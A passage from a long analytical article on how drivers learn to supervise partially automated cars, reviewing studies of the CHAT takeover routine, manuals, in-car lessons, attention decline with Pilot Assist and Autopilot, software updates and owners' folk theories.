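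Manser and colleagues nonetheless conclude that any training improves trust and performance compared with none, and Greatbatch and colleagues cite their work for a similar claim. The experiments provide little support for this conclusion. Everyone on the test track had some training, so there was no untrained group. Manser and colleagues also write that neither type of training gave drivers a performance advantage in the simulator.

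The evidence that instruction improves knowledge is stronger. Manser and colleagues cite a University of Iowa experiment by McDonald and colleagues (2017), in which written test scores rose whether people had read the manual or watched a demonstration. Greatbatch and colleagues report that in a six-month study by Carney and colleagues (2022), drivers who learned only by using the system never caught up with those who had received brief formal instruction. Receiving the information seems to matter more than whether it comes from a page, a screen or a person.

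### A routine for taking over

Shaw and colleagues built their course around the moment when a Level 3 car prompts its driver to take over. They taught a routine called CHAT, for check, assess, take over. The driver checks himself, the hazards around him, all his mirrors and his blind spot. He then assesses his position, the road, the situation and his next step, and only then takes the controls. CHAT is modelled on "mirror, signal, manoeuvre", which British drivers learn in driving lessons.

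Pilots memorise checklists to recall them quickly in an emergency. Shaw and colleagues wanted the same speed, but they thought people who learn a list without the reasons for it can't adapt it to an unfamiliar situation. The first half of their course therefore explained the levels of automation, the limits of a Level 3 car and what remains the driver's job. Later, trainees looked at an overhead picture of a car in traffic and imagined that the car had just asked them to take over. They searched the picture for the vehicles they would need to check, and a commentary then explained the answer.

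The researchers recruited 25 people, mostly staff and postgraduate students at the University of Nottingham, and left out one who admitted playing with the simulator. Eleven took the CHAT course as a set of slides narrated by a professional actor. The other 13 read a manual that the researchers had adapted from Tesla's, with a similar number of warnings. Each group had 15 minutes. Everyone then practised for about five minutes on an empty simulated road, including a takeover.

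In the main drive, participants drove by hand to a dual carriageway, switched on the automation and spent about ten minutes doing what they liked with phones, laptops or books they had brought. They knew the car would prompt them to take over and that they would then have to leave at the next exit. The car gave them 60 seconds to prepare, which they could cut short, and then counted down ten more seconds. As the 60 seconds began, another car came up close behind and stayed there, clearly visible in the mirrors, until the participant took control.

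Ten of the 11 drivers who had taken the CHAT course (about 90%) noticed the tailgating car, against three of the 13 who had read the manual (23%, though the University of Nottingham's (2020) press release gives 24%). The difference is too large to put down to chance, but the groups were too small to measure it precisely. The exact 95% confidence intervals are 59% to nearly 100% for the CHAT course and 5% to 54% for the manual.

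Other measures of looking point the same way.

| Average per driver | CHAT course | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror checks in ten minutes of automated driving | 37.8 | 15.8 |
| Mirror checks during the handover | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Time from the request to the first look at the road | 7.3 s | 21.3 s |
| Time from that look to the last glance at their own task | 1.8 s | 11.2 s |

The manual readers took about three and a half times as long as the CHAT drivers to pay full attention to driving, at 32.5 seconds against 9.1 when the averages in the last two rows are added. The University of Nottingham says they took almost ten times longer, which these averages do not support. The CHAT drivers also had less to put away, since five of the 11 were not busy with a task of their own when the request came, against three of the 13 manual readers. The course may have persuaded some of them to put their phones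 down early, which would be a benefit, but in groups of this size the difference could also be luck.

The test closely matched the lesson, because the course told drivers to check all their mirrors and the tailgating car was visible only in the mirrors. The experiment therefore shows that people follow a short, specific instruction a few minutes after hearing it. That is still useful to know, because the drivers who read the manual were also experienced, yet only four of the 13 glanced at the rear-view mirror during the handover, and one of those four didn't notice the car.

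The benefit did not extend to driving. After the takeover, Shaw and colleagues found no difference between the groups in how steadily drivers kept their lane, how often they corrected the steering or how close they came to other vehicles. The CHAT drivers did wait longer between their last mirror check and moving into the next lane, 4.3 seconds against 2.2, which the researchers interpreted as caution. They also argue that a lane change can't be judged by its speed, since a driver may move quickly because he already knows the lane is clear or because he hasn't thought to look. That is fair, but the study still provides no evidence that drivers who noticed more also drove better. The tailgating car dropped back as soon as the driver took control, so drivers gained nothing from having seen it.

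The results on trust are also hard to interpret. After the drive, trust and intention to use automation both rose among the manual readers but didn't change among the CHAT drivers. Shaw and colleagues see the rise in trust as a sign of poor understanding, but the simulated car had just driven for ten minutes without a mistake, which is some reason to trust it more. A single score after an uneventful drive can't show whether a driver would withdraw that trust in time.

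The routine is also limited for most supervisors today because it begins with a request. Level 2 drivers may not get one, and after a silent failure in a bend they have no time to check and assess unless they have been doing both all along. Even at Level 3, the minute's notice in the experiment is much longer than the ten seconds in the United Nations rules, and the average CHAT driver took 7.3 seconds just to look up. Drivers would probably have hurried with less notice, but the experiment didn't test whether they could complete the whole routine in ten seconds.

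### Practising in a simulator

Reading about a takeover does not give drivers practice in steering after one. In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour*, Large, Burnett and colleagues (2019) had people use a simulated Level 3 car over a working week. The drivers swerved a good deal just after taking over, but less as the week went on. They also swerved less when the handover included advice meant to help them understand the traffic. Shaw and colleagues, from the same research group, report that drivers' control of the car improved significantly between the first and second drives, so they gave their own participants a practice takeover.

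The drivers got worse at the rest of the job with practice. As the week went on, they spent longer on their own activities after the alert to prepare for a handover, and put less effort into checking their surroundings. The researchers had told them what they were responsible for, so ignorance of the rules can't fully explain the decline. Large and colleagues also found that trust rose through the week, despite an unexpected emergency handover on the fourth day. Drivers notice immediately when they swerve, but skipping a mirror check usually has no consequence, so with repetition they can come to think they don't need to check.

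A good practice session would therefore have to show drivers the consequences of skipping the mirror check. If the tailgating car had stayed close and moved alongside just as the driver changed lanes, a driver who hadn't checked the mirror would have learned why the check was on the list. In a simulator, he could learn this without getting hurt.

### Keeping watch for longer

The evidence for training is weakest on sustained attention, as one would expect from Bainbridge's argument. During the automated part of the journey, the CHAT drivers checked a mirror about every 16 seconds, and the drivers who had read the manual did so about every 38. But that part lasted ten minutes, well short of the half-hour in the experiments Bainbridge cited, so the result can't show whether the course delays the decline in attention.

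The CHAT course gives drivers something to do while they watch. Shaw and colleagues group monitoring tasks by how often they need doing. Keeping the lane and the distance to the car ahead takes continuous attention, and a Level 3 system does this for the driver. Planning for hazards and lane changes requires a look every few seconds or minutes, and following the route requires one every few minutes or hours. Shaw and colleagues ask drivers to keep doing these last two tasks, so that they can predict when they will have to take over and know what they will have to do next. A list of things to look for is probably easier to follow than an order to stay alert. The list wouldn't be enough at Level 2, where drivers also have to monitor the steering and speed.

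Manser and colleagues doubt that a single course is enough. They recommend spreading training over time, perhaps with a car that monitors the driver and gives him periodic feedback. This would at least address the main weakness of a lesson before first use, which is that the driver has not yet experienced the boredom of supervising the system. In the first week he watches it anyway because he is curious about it. He needs the lesson more after several months in which nothing has gone wrong.

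### Would drivers take the training?

Because training only helps drivers who take it, Greatbatch and colleagues measured how many people would take optional lessons. They advertised for people interested in electric cars, to avoid attracting automation enthusiasts, and chose 61 who had used Level 2 features no more than three times in any one vehicle. The car was a Ford Mustang Mach-E with its badges covered. The researchers described it as a prototype and gave its automation an invented name. They asked the drivers to use the automation on a 107-mile round trip, mostly on an interstate highway, and mentioned that they could consult the training materials if they had questions.

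Every driver found a short flip-book on the passenger seat. Thirty could also watch a video on a tablet beside the car's own screen, but only while parked. The other 31 had interactive lessons on the same tablet. At six places on the route, a voice suggested that this might be a good time to learn about the system, and the driver could tap the screen to hear a clip or postpone it. The clips lasted from 15 seconds to about a minute each and about three minutes in total, roughly the same as the video. Both formats covered much of the same material, including what the system could not do.

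Of the drivers offered the interactive lessons, 87% said they used them, compared with 63% for the video and 56% for the flip-book. Recordings from the car show that 25 of the 31 drivers (81%) completed five or six of the lessons and five completed none. The researchers had spaced the lessons along the route, but sixteen drivers, about half, played all six in a row at the first prompt. Reviewers of the recordings judged that the driver was paying attention to all the messages in 40 of 54 listening sessions.

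That is a high uptake for optional lessons. However, the drivers were paid volunteers in an unfamiliar car, and a researcher had just asked them to use a feature that most of them barely knew. An owner who has already worked out which button to press has less reason to listen. The lessons were also only a fifth as long as the CHAT course. The comparison with the video is a little unfair, because watching it delayed the trip, whereas the interactive lessons took no extra time.

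Greatbatch and colleagues found that drivers given the interactive lessons had the automation on for 74% of the outward journey, against 55% for drivers given the video. On the way back the gap narrowed to 77% against 63%, which could be chance. The study did not test whether the lessons worked. Greater use is a success if the aim is to get people to try the system, but it could make driving safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the drivers who used the system more also watched the road.

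The format is risky because drivers have to listen to a lesson and tap a screen while supervising the car. The researchers limited this risk by choosing a route with light traffic and placing the prompts on straight stretches with no merging vehicles. A manufacturer would need software to find such places on any road, at any hour, and to delay the lesson when a lorry is about to pull in. Playing the lessons while the car is parked or charging would avoid most of the risk, but fewer drivers might then bother with them.

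### Manuals, dealers and second-hand cars

Most owners get no lessons like these. Greatbatch and colleagues review several American surveys of what owners use instead. In one by McDonald and colleagues (2018), the manual was the most common source of information for early owners of such systems, yet fewer than half had consulted it. About one in ten had looked online. Drivers in focus groups run by Lubkowski and colleagues (2021) said they looked things up when they needed to and did not read the manual through. Some found it confusing because it also described features their version of the car lacked.

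The experiments therefore tested manuals under better conditions than they get at home. Shaw and colleagues asked people to read one carefully for 15 minutes, and most still missed the tailgating car. Manuals probably serve supervisors poorly because of their purpose as well as their length. A manual explains what each function does and lists conditions in which it may fail, but a driver needs to know where to look and when.

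Dealers reach more people, though unevenly. In a study by Lubkowski and colleagues, more than 75% of participants had received some instruction on Level 2 systems at a dealership, but fewer than 17% described it as formal. Those who had received formal instruction rated it as more effective, though these ratings don't measure what they learned. Owners in four focus groups run by Greatbatch and colleagues were unenthusiastic about a demonstration by dealership staff. Some liked the convenience of learning where they bought the car, but others questioned the quality of the instruction and did not want to lengthen a purchase that already took too long. They preferred to learn in the car, at their own pace, with the controls in front of them.

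Many of the owners in these groups had learned from their children or close friends. This is convenient, and someone who uses the same car every day may explain it better than a salesman can, but mistakes can spread the same way. Some owners confused lane centering with a feature that only corrects the car when it drifts, and some believed they could stop paying attention to the road.

Training at the point of sale also misses everyone who comes to the car later. In a survey by Reagan and colleagues (2023), owners of used vehicles were less able than owners of new ones to explain features such as adaptive cruise control. Someone who buys from a private seller never meets a dealer. A lesson for the buyer would also miss many other drivers, such as borrowers and family members. According to Tefft and colleagues (2019), someone other than the registered owner was driving about two in five of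 the vehicles involved in fatal crashes in the United States. That figure covers vehicles of all kinds and doesn't show that unfamiliarity caused any of the crashes.

Software updates create the same problem for the original buyer, because training before first use can't cover a function added a year later. Owners in the focus groups often didn't know when their car had received an update, and said they would be more likely to take training if the maker told them what had changed.

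A lesson in the car could reach all these people, if the car can recognise a new driver. In the RAC Foundation's *Introducing CHAT (CHeck, Assess and Takeover)*, the foundation's director, Steve Gooding, suggests that manufacturers use the screens and voices already in their cars to coach drivers. He expects changes to the driving test to help new drivers, but these would not help the roughly 40 million people in Britain who already hold a licence and do not expect to take another test. In a survey by Abraham and colleagues (2017), cited by Manser and colleagues, 35% of car owners said they would have preferred the car to teach them about its technology.

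### From the simulator to the road

For any of this training to prevent crashes, drivers would have to remember it for months, apply it when they are not expecting trouble, and turn what they notice into better decisions. The experiments on manuals, demonstrations and the CHAT routine tested people on the day they were trained. Shaw and colleagues say they don't know whether their drivers would have kept up the mirror checks. The drivers were alone in the car with four cameras and had just heard what good driving looks like, and the University of Nottingham acknowledges that the training probably motivated them to behave in a particular way during the drive.

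The drivers also knew a takeover was coming. None of the four experiments made the automation fail silently to see whether trained drivers would intervene sooner, so the skill a Level 2 supervisor most needs went untested. Researchers could test it with a simple experiment. They would train one group, leave another untrained, wait three months, and then have a simulated car fail to brake for a stationary vehicle at the end of a long, uneventful drive. Each driver could take part only once, because a second failure would not surprise them.

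Nor did any of the four measure crashes. To do so, researchers would need far more drivers than a laboratory can test. Suppose that one driver in 25 crashes each year, that a tenth of those crashes happen with the automation on, and that training prevents a fifth of that tenth. The yearly risk of such a crash would fall from 0.4% (*p*) to 0.32% (*q*). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of drivers needed in each group is

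7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)² ≈ 88,000.

The crash rates here are illustrative, and a trial of a more effective course could be smaller. But the calculation shows why researchers count glances and mirror checks, which differ visibly between groups of a dozen people. Counting crashes among a few thousand trained owners would prove little. On these figures, even the nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas that had Full Self-Driving (Supervised) by June 2026 would be too few, and the tutorial and quiz are compulsory in the Netherlands, so there is no untrained group for comparison.

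## What do drivers learn from months of use?

Owners who learn to supervise an automated car by driving it get prompt feedback when they misuse the controls, but hardly any when their attention lapses. This suggests that with use, drivers will get better at working the controls and recognising the system limits they have encountered, and worse at watching the road. Field studies mostly fit this prediction, but they are small and the cars in them are now old.

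### How understanding and trust grow

Drivers learn fastest in the first few hours. Beggiato and colleagues (2015) had 15 people who had never used adaptive cruise control drive the same route ten times over two months. According to *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022), the drivers improved steeply in the first session and levelled off after the fifth, about 115 miles in. Their trust in the system followed a similar curve. They were less aware of the limits they had not run into themselves. For example, a driver who has read that the system may miss a stationary car, and who then follows moving traffic for a hundred miles, has had no reminder of that warning.

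Carney and colleagues also cite focus groups by Jenness and colleagues (2019), in which several recent buyers said they had learned most from trying the system out and from meeting real situations it could not handle. Novakazi and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion from the driving data of 132 people and interviews with 12 drivers. What drivers learn therefore depends on the situations they meet as well as on how far they drive. A commuter may know exactly where the system works poorly on his usual motorway but have no idea how it responds to a motorcycle.

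### Six months with adaptive cruise control

Carney and colleagues ran a six-month study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity funded by motoring clubs. They followed people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control, and 37 completed the study. These drivers took the same test six times. It had 20 true-or-false statements and three traffic scenes in which they had to say what the car would do. They also rated how sure they were of their answers.

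| Average score | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 68.6% | 73.7% | 74.9% |
| What the system does | 89.5% | 90.2% | 87.8% |
| The system's limits | 57.5% | 64.5% | 65.9% |
| Confidence | 70.6% | 79.4% | 84.1% |

From the start, the owners knew what the system did. They knew much less about its limits, and after six months they still got a third of the questions about limits wrong. (Someone who guessed the true-or-false questions on limits and failed the three scenes would score about 40%.) Most of the improvement came in the first month. After that, their knowledge of the limits hardly changed, but their confidence kept rising.

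Even the early improvement is uncertain. With 37 people, the gains in the overall score (*p* = 0.08) and on limits (*p* = 0.07) could both be chance. Taking the same test six times may also have raised scores. The rise in confidence is much too large to be chance, but the two scales are not directly comparable, because a driver with no confidence in any answer would still score 25%.

Carney and colleagues then sorted the owners by their final scores and confidence. Ten knew the system well and were confident, and eight knew it well but were less confident. Seven scored badly and had some doubts. The other twelve averaged only 67% on the questions, yet they were almost as confident as the best group. Carey's press release for AAA, *When It Comes to New Vehicle Technology, Practice Doesn't Make Perfect*, describes these overconfident drivers as a small group, but they were a third of the sample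 and the largest of the four groups.

The overconfident group's average score fell by about four points over the six months, while its confidence rose by more than 18. Part of the fall in score may come from how the study grouped drivers, because anyone who happened to do badly on the last test was more likely to be put in a low-scoring group. That would make the group seem to have got worse. The study is therefore stronger evidence that many owners ended up confident but wrong than that using the system caused this.

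Some of the mistakes Carey lists would be dangerous on a motorway. Some drivers believed that adaptive cruise control would react to stationary objects in their lane, such as construction cones, or that it worked in all weather. Others believed that it would steer to keep the car in its lane, which it never does. A driver can hold the belief about stationary objects for years without testing it, because few people leave cruise control on while approaching a cone.

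The study is weaker evidence than it seems for Greatbatch and colleagues' view that self-taught owners never catch up with briefly instructed ones. The instructed drivers came from an earlier experiment by Gaspar and colleagues (2021), which formed one group with a strong understanding of cruise control and another with a weak one. The owners scored between the two. But Gaspar and colleagues had screened people as well as trained them, so the strong group's lead may come partly from selection rather than training.

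At the end of the six months, 27 of the owners drove a simulator in which the cruise control failed to respond to three hazards. When the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a slow motorcycle, the owners reacted later than the strong group had. They reacted to the other two hazards, a work zone and a car drifting towards the hard shoulder, about as fast as the strong group. They were clearly faster than the weak group only in reacting to the drifting car. Nobody had tested the owners' driving at the start, so the results can't show whether they had improved.

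### What happens to attention

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to record what people do once lane centering takes over the steering too. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports on ten volunteers who drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The longer the volunteers used it, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel.

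IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) originally said that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month, and 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. After finding errors in how the researchers had coded the video, IIHS raised the figures to more than three times and 17 times. It now describes the 17 as a change since the beginning of the study. In a later analysis of the same drivers, however, 17 is the ratio of the odds with Pilot Assist to the odds in manual driving during the last two weeks. The odds in the last two weeks were 9.6 times the odds in the first two, with a margin of error from 2.7 to 33.

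That later analysis, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), added 19 people who drove the same two cars after the first ten drivers. The table shows how much of their motorway time drivers spent using their eyes and hands for something other than driving, such as a phone, a screen, food or grooming.

| Drivers | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist |
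|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, 2016–17 | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 2.6 |
| Ten, 2017–18 | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 3.0 |
| Nine, 2018–19 | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 25.9 |

In their first two weeks, the 2016–17 and 2017–18 drivers were less distracted with Pilot Assist on than when driving by hand, presumably because they were still wary of it. In the next two weeks, they were more distracted with it on. The 2018–19 drivers were about twice as distracted with Pilot Assist as without it from the start, and this changed little.

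Several things could explain why the last group differed. Volvo had updated the software twice by then, and the researchers had started recruiting people who drove more on motorways. They had also changed how they introduced the car. Earlier volunteers heard mainly about where the system worked and what its limits were, while the last group heard mainly about its benefits. Reagan and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't separate these influences, so it's unclear whether the new introduction made people less careful.

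The small number of hours is a bigger problem than the small number of drivers. The 2016–17 drivers' share of time with both hands off the wheel rose from 0.5% to 6.2%. All ten drivers together had both hands off for about half a minute in 1.6 hours of Pilot Assist, and later for just under four minutes in one hour. One relaxed driver could account for the whole increase. The group with by far the most data was distracted from the start, so the Volvo studies are better evidence that people are less attentive with lane centering than that their attention declines gradually.

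The type of road may matter too. McDonnell and colleagues (2023), discussed by Reagan and colleagues, tested drivers before and after six weeks of using partial automation. Afterwards, their mental workload was higher with the automation on than in manual driving. Workload with the automation on had fallen since the first test only on the simpler motorway. Drivers' attention may therefore drift first on the easy, familiar roads where they use the system most.

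It is also unclear how much harm the extra distraction does. Eating a sandwich should be safer while the car steers than while the driver does. But a driver who eats more often because the car is steering may lose that advantage, and Reagan and colleagues think researchers have yet to show which effect is larger.

### Learning the reminders

IIHS and MIT also studied how drivers adapt to attention reminders. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Each had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road. In the 2021 and 2022 software the cars ran, Autopilot, Tesla's simpler Level 2 system, judged attention only by the force of the driver's hands on the wheel, without using the cabin camera.

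The volunteers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. Of these reminders, 98% stopped at the first stage, a silent message with a flashing light on the screen. In 72 cases the driver did not respond in time and the warnings escalated. In 16 of those cases, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

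| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Time to put a hand on the wheel, if both were off | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned to respond to the alerts more quickly. The first-stage reminders did get shorter, but drivers with both hands off the wheel took just as long to put one back. A clearer change is that drivers triggered more warnings but let fewer escalate. After a reminder ended, they also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner in week 4 than in week 1.

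The researchers coded video from ten seconds before each first-stage reminder to ten seconds after it. Between the first and fourth weeks, the share of this time that drivers spent looking away from both the road and the car's screen rose by 9 percentage points, as did the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving. The share they spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 points. These figures cover only the moments around reminders, and in about a third of cases the video was too poor to code the driver's eyes. The changes are still in the same direction as those in the Volvo results.

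A reminder gives a driver the kind of feedback that a lapse of attention usually doesn't. It comes soon after the behaviour that triggers it, follows a familiar sequence, and stops when he responds. The volunteers had an average of 276 reminders each in a month, which gave them plenty of practice. Mueller and colleagues cite a study by Atwood, Guo and Blanco (2019), which found that people develop an internal timer for the first alert after fairly brief use. The driver learns how long he can be inattentive before the car alerts him. He may then come to treat that interval as safe, although a lorry ahead can brake at any point in it.

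Drivers also learn what triggers a reminder. In about half of the first-stage cases with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel before the reminder began but was not moving the wheel enough for the sensor to register. A driver who is warned while holding the wheel and watching the road can reasonably conclude that the warning concerns the sensor and not his attention. IIHS president David Harkey makes a similar point in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), saying that people who learn that paying attention means moving the wheel slightly every few seconds will do that.

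Another drawback of the first-stage reminder was that drivers had to look away from the road to read it, because it appeared only on the central screen. They looked towards the road 77% of the time before a reminder and 56% during it, and they spent most of the difference looking at the screen.

### Could drivers learn good habits the same way?

Escalated warnings per mile fell by 64% in a month, and lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, two and then one. Mueller and colleagues are optimistic, arguing that if drivers adapt so quickly to the car's demands, well-designed safeguards can lead them to behave more safely.

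The lockouts are weak evidence for this, because one driver had 12 of the 16. He had fewer as the month went on and may have learned from them, but he is one person. There was also no comparison group whose cars gave the same reminders without the threat of a lockout. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, and two of them once did so only two seconds after the lockout. They may not have understood what had happened, and a lockout would teach them little if they thought the system had broken down.

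The fall in escalated warnings is more convincing because it is less likely to be due to chance and is what one would expect after so much practice. But it shows that drivers learned to meet the sensor's requirements over a period when they also looked away from the road more. If the car had responded to where they were looking, the same process might have taught them to keep their eyes on the road. It is reasonable to hope for this in newer cars with cameras, but Mueller and colleagues could not test it with a 2020 Model 3.

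A month is also a short time compared with the ten years an owner may keep a car. The participants were getting used to the car as well as to Autopilot, and Mueller and colleagues don't know whether the volunteers' behaviour had settled by the fourth week. Larger trials have been of similar length. The *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, a project for the American road-safety regulator, recruited 120 drivers but lent each a car for only four weeks. In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues observed drivers for six to eight weeks.

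### Why better automation gives less practice

The 14 drivers had thousands of reminders to learn from, but they would have had far fewer chances to learn from serious failures. The number of chances an owner gets depends on how often the car would crash or do something dangerous if the driver did not step in. Suppose an owner drives 10,000 miles a year with the automation on.

| The car needs rescuing once every | Cases the driver meets | Chance of a year with none |
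|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 100 a year | Practically zero |
| 10,000 miles | 1 a year | 37% |
| 200,000 miles | 1 in 20 years | 95% |

The driver of the first car gets a lesson every few days, while most owners of the third car would sell it before getting one. Any who did need to step in would be doing it for the first time, after years of looking away without consequence.

A driver also can't tell from his own experience which of these cars he has. If the need for a rescue arises at random, at a constant rate of *u* per mile, the chance of driving *m* miles without one is e^(−*um*). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

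*u* = ln 20 / *m* ≈ 3/*m*.

After 10,000 miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about one per 3,300 miles. A driver who covers that distance in a year without trouble therefore can't rule out that his car fails three times a year on average. To rule out a rate worse than one failure per 200,000 miles, he would need about 600,000 miles without a failure, or 60 years of driving, and most people would feel they knew the car long before then.

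The calculation overstates the driver's knowledge in one respect, because failures are not spread evenly over the road network. Driving ten thousand miles on the same commute teaches him little about how the automation will handle an unfamiliar junction. He may also misread the cases he does meet. If he brakes for a stationary car before the automation reacts, which is usually the safe choice, he never finds out whether it would have stopped.

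Crashes depend on how many rescues the driver misses, so a driver with less practice may still crash less often if the car is reliable enough to need few rescues. Suppose the driver of the first car is alert and misses only one rescue in 1,000, or one every ten years. The driver of the second car, less attentive and out of practice, might miss one in five, or one every five years. The third driver might miss half, but that would be only one every 40 years. On these invented figures the second car is the most dangerous, even though it needs rescuing a hundredth as often as the first. Whether real cars become more dangerous before they become safer depends on how quickly drivers' vigilance falls as reliability rises, which the IIHS and MIT studies did not measure.

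A failure that is rare for each owner can still be common across a fleet. About 40,000 cars used Tesla's system in the Netherlands in June 2026. If each covered 10,000 miles a year and had a failure that required the driver to rescue it once every 200,000 miles, there would be 2,000 such failures a year, but about nineteen in twenty owners would not experience one that year.

### When the car changes

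Updates make a driver's experience less useful because some of it was with software no longer in the car. In the Volvo study, dealers updated the cars during routine servicing in June 2017 and July 2018, without the researchers asking them to. The dealers' paperwork confirmed the updates but gave little detail. On a test drive after the first update, a researcher who knew the old version noticed that the car now kept steering past exits without lane lines, in tunnels and through curves, where it had previously stopped steering. Volvo confirmed to the researchers in 2023 that it had meant to make lane centering available more continuously.

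Drivers would probably welcome such an update. But a driver whose system disengaged at the same exit every morning was reminded daily to be ready to steer. After the update he would lose that reminder and the practice of taking over, and he might reasonably conclude that the car could now handle exits generally. If it still failed at a few of them, he would be less ready to steer than before.

The second update added a warning picture of hands on a wheel, which turned from amber to red, and made the tones more urgent. Later drivers took their hands off the wheel for shorter periods than the first group had, as Volvo intended, but the groups differed in other ways, so it is hard to attribute the change to the update alone.

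Tesla updates its cars more often. Mueller and colleagues list twelve software versions in the cars of their 14 volunteers. At 10,000 miles a year, a driver who receives a new version every month covers only about 830 miles with each. Most updates leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged, so treating every version as a new system would be too strict, but the driver rarely knows which part has changed. If he did treat each version as new, after a month without failures he could rule out only failures more frequent than about one every 280 miles.

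For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American drivers who faced this uncertainty, 12 of them Tesla owners. One driver described "the latest bout" of phantom braking, in which the car brakes hard for no visible reason. Perry and Ammari suggest that such bouts may follow updates, but the driver had no way to check. Another driver's car used to jerk at the gravel road to his house. He reported this several times by pressing a button that sends a recording to the manufacturer's engineers. An update eventually seemed to fix the problem, but he never found out whether his reports had helped.

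### Theories of one's own

The drivers in these interviews had all owned their cars for at least six months and had worked out explanations, which researchers call folk theories, of what the automation could detect and why it behaved as it did. One driver had seen his car swerve around a deer but drive straight through potholes and over large boxes, and concluded that it recognised only some kinds of object. Another thought the car stopped at the crest of a hill because it couldn't see the road beyond.

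A driver's theory about the car can be useful even if it isn't technically correct. One driver had learned at a construction site that the car would follow painted lines even where they ran under a concrete barrier, and now took control whenever he saw lines like that. Another had noticed that the car slowed down too late after leaving a motorway, so he slowed it himself. Both had turned an unpleasant surprise into a rule about where to intervene, which is a large part of what a supervisor needs to know.

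Other theories were less helpful. One man noticed that his car struggled on empty roads in Montana and North Dakota, and decided that it always needed other traffic around it to work. Perry and Ammari consider this an imprecise account of machine learning, and it could lead him to trust the car more in busy traffic. Nobody could satisfactorily explain phantom braking, though one driver suspected that the shadows of overpasses caused it. A driver who can't predict when the car will brake can only stay ready to override it.

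As they grew more confident, some drivers also changed the car's settings. One said he was extremely cautious on his first drives, then gradually chose more aggressive driving styles as he got to know the software. Trust can also change the task in this way, because a car that follows more closely or changes lanes more readily gives its supervisor less time to react. The same person could be tense on one road and relaxed on another. One man found it exhausting to be always a fraction of a second from grabbing the wheel, but said that on the motorway you could now sing, dance and eat dinner, as long as you held the wheel and watched the road.

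Ten of the 12 Tesla owners were using an older version that Tesla called FSD Beta, so their list of the car's weaknesses is out of date, though the way they arrived at their theories is probably still relevant. But Perry and Ammari found many of their volunteers through Reddit, Twitter and Facebook, and people who discuss their cars online may think about them more than most owners do.

### Lessons from other people

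Drivers who rarely see a failure themselves may learn about failures from the news, forums and videos. These sources can alert drivers to a danger without showing them how to avoid it. In the interviews, one Tesla owner described reading about a crash that the manufacturer blamed on a driver's choice of the shortest following distance. She then used some features less, although she had had no trouble herself. But she also thought the shortest setting was necessary where she lived, because other drivers cut into any larger gap.

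The same woman had read that Autopilot often switches itself off just before a crash, which made her uneasy about how readily her own car handed back control. This second-hand knowledge may have improved her supervision by giving her a reason to be ready to take over before the car alerted her.

Online videos can teach drivers that they don't need to watch the road. Mueller and colleagues mention the many social media clips that show drivers ignoring it for long periods. These clips mislead because most such trips end well. If a car needs its driver to intervene once every 10,000 miles, a ten-mile trip will require no intervention 99.9% of the time, and viewers will see an inattentive driver come to no harm.

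News of a success can mislead in the same way. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, retell the story of a man who had a heart attack and let his Tesla drive him 13 miles to an emergency room. They consider his reliance on the car justified, and he may have had no better option. But he could hardly have supervised the car in that condition, so an owner who took the story as a guide to ordinary use would learn the wrong lesson.

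Mukherjee and colleagues also summarise a larger study by Nordhoff and colleagues (2023), who interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and FSD Beta. Some drivers knowingly broke the rules of use, and others used the system in unsafe places because they were inexperienced or unsure of its limits. Better information might help the second group, but the first group already knew the rules and may have learned from months of uneventful driving that they didn't seem to matter.

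Each driver sees few failures but can learn about others from owners' forums, since a thousand owners together drive ten million miles a year. Forum posts can be useful for learning that the car sometimes fails at a certain kind of junction. But people seldom post about drives on which nothing happened, so a reader can't tell whether the car fails there once in ten visits or once in ten thousand.

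## Do people who supervise lose the ability to drive?

Owners whose cars do most of the steering get less practice at driving. They may handle the car clumsily for a few seconds after taking over, because they have not felt how it responds since they let go of the wheel. Their skill may also fade over months or years, and people who learn to drive in an automated car may never acquire that skill. Researchers have measured the brief clumsiness in drivers, but the best evidence on fading skill comes from airline pilots, and the evidence on new drivers is mostly indirect.

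### The first seconds after a takeover

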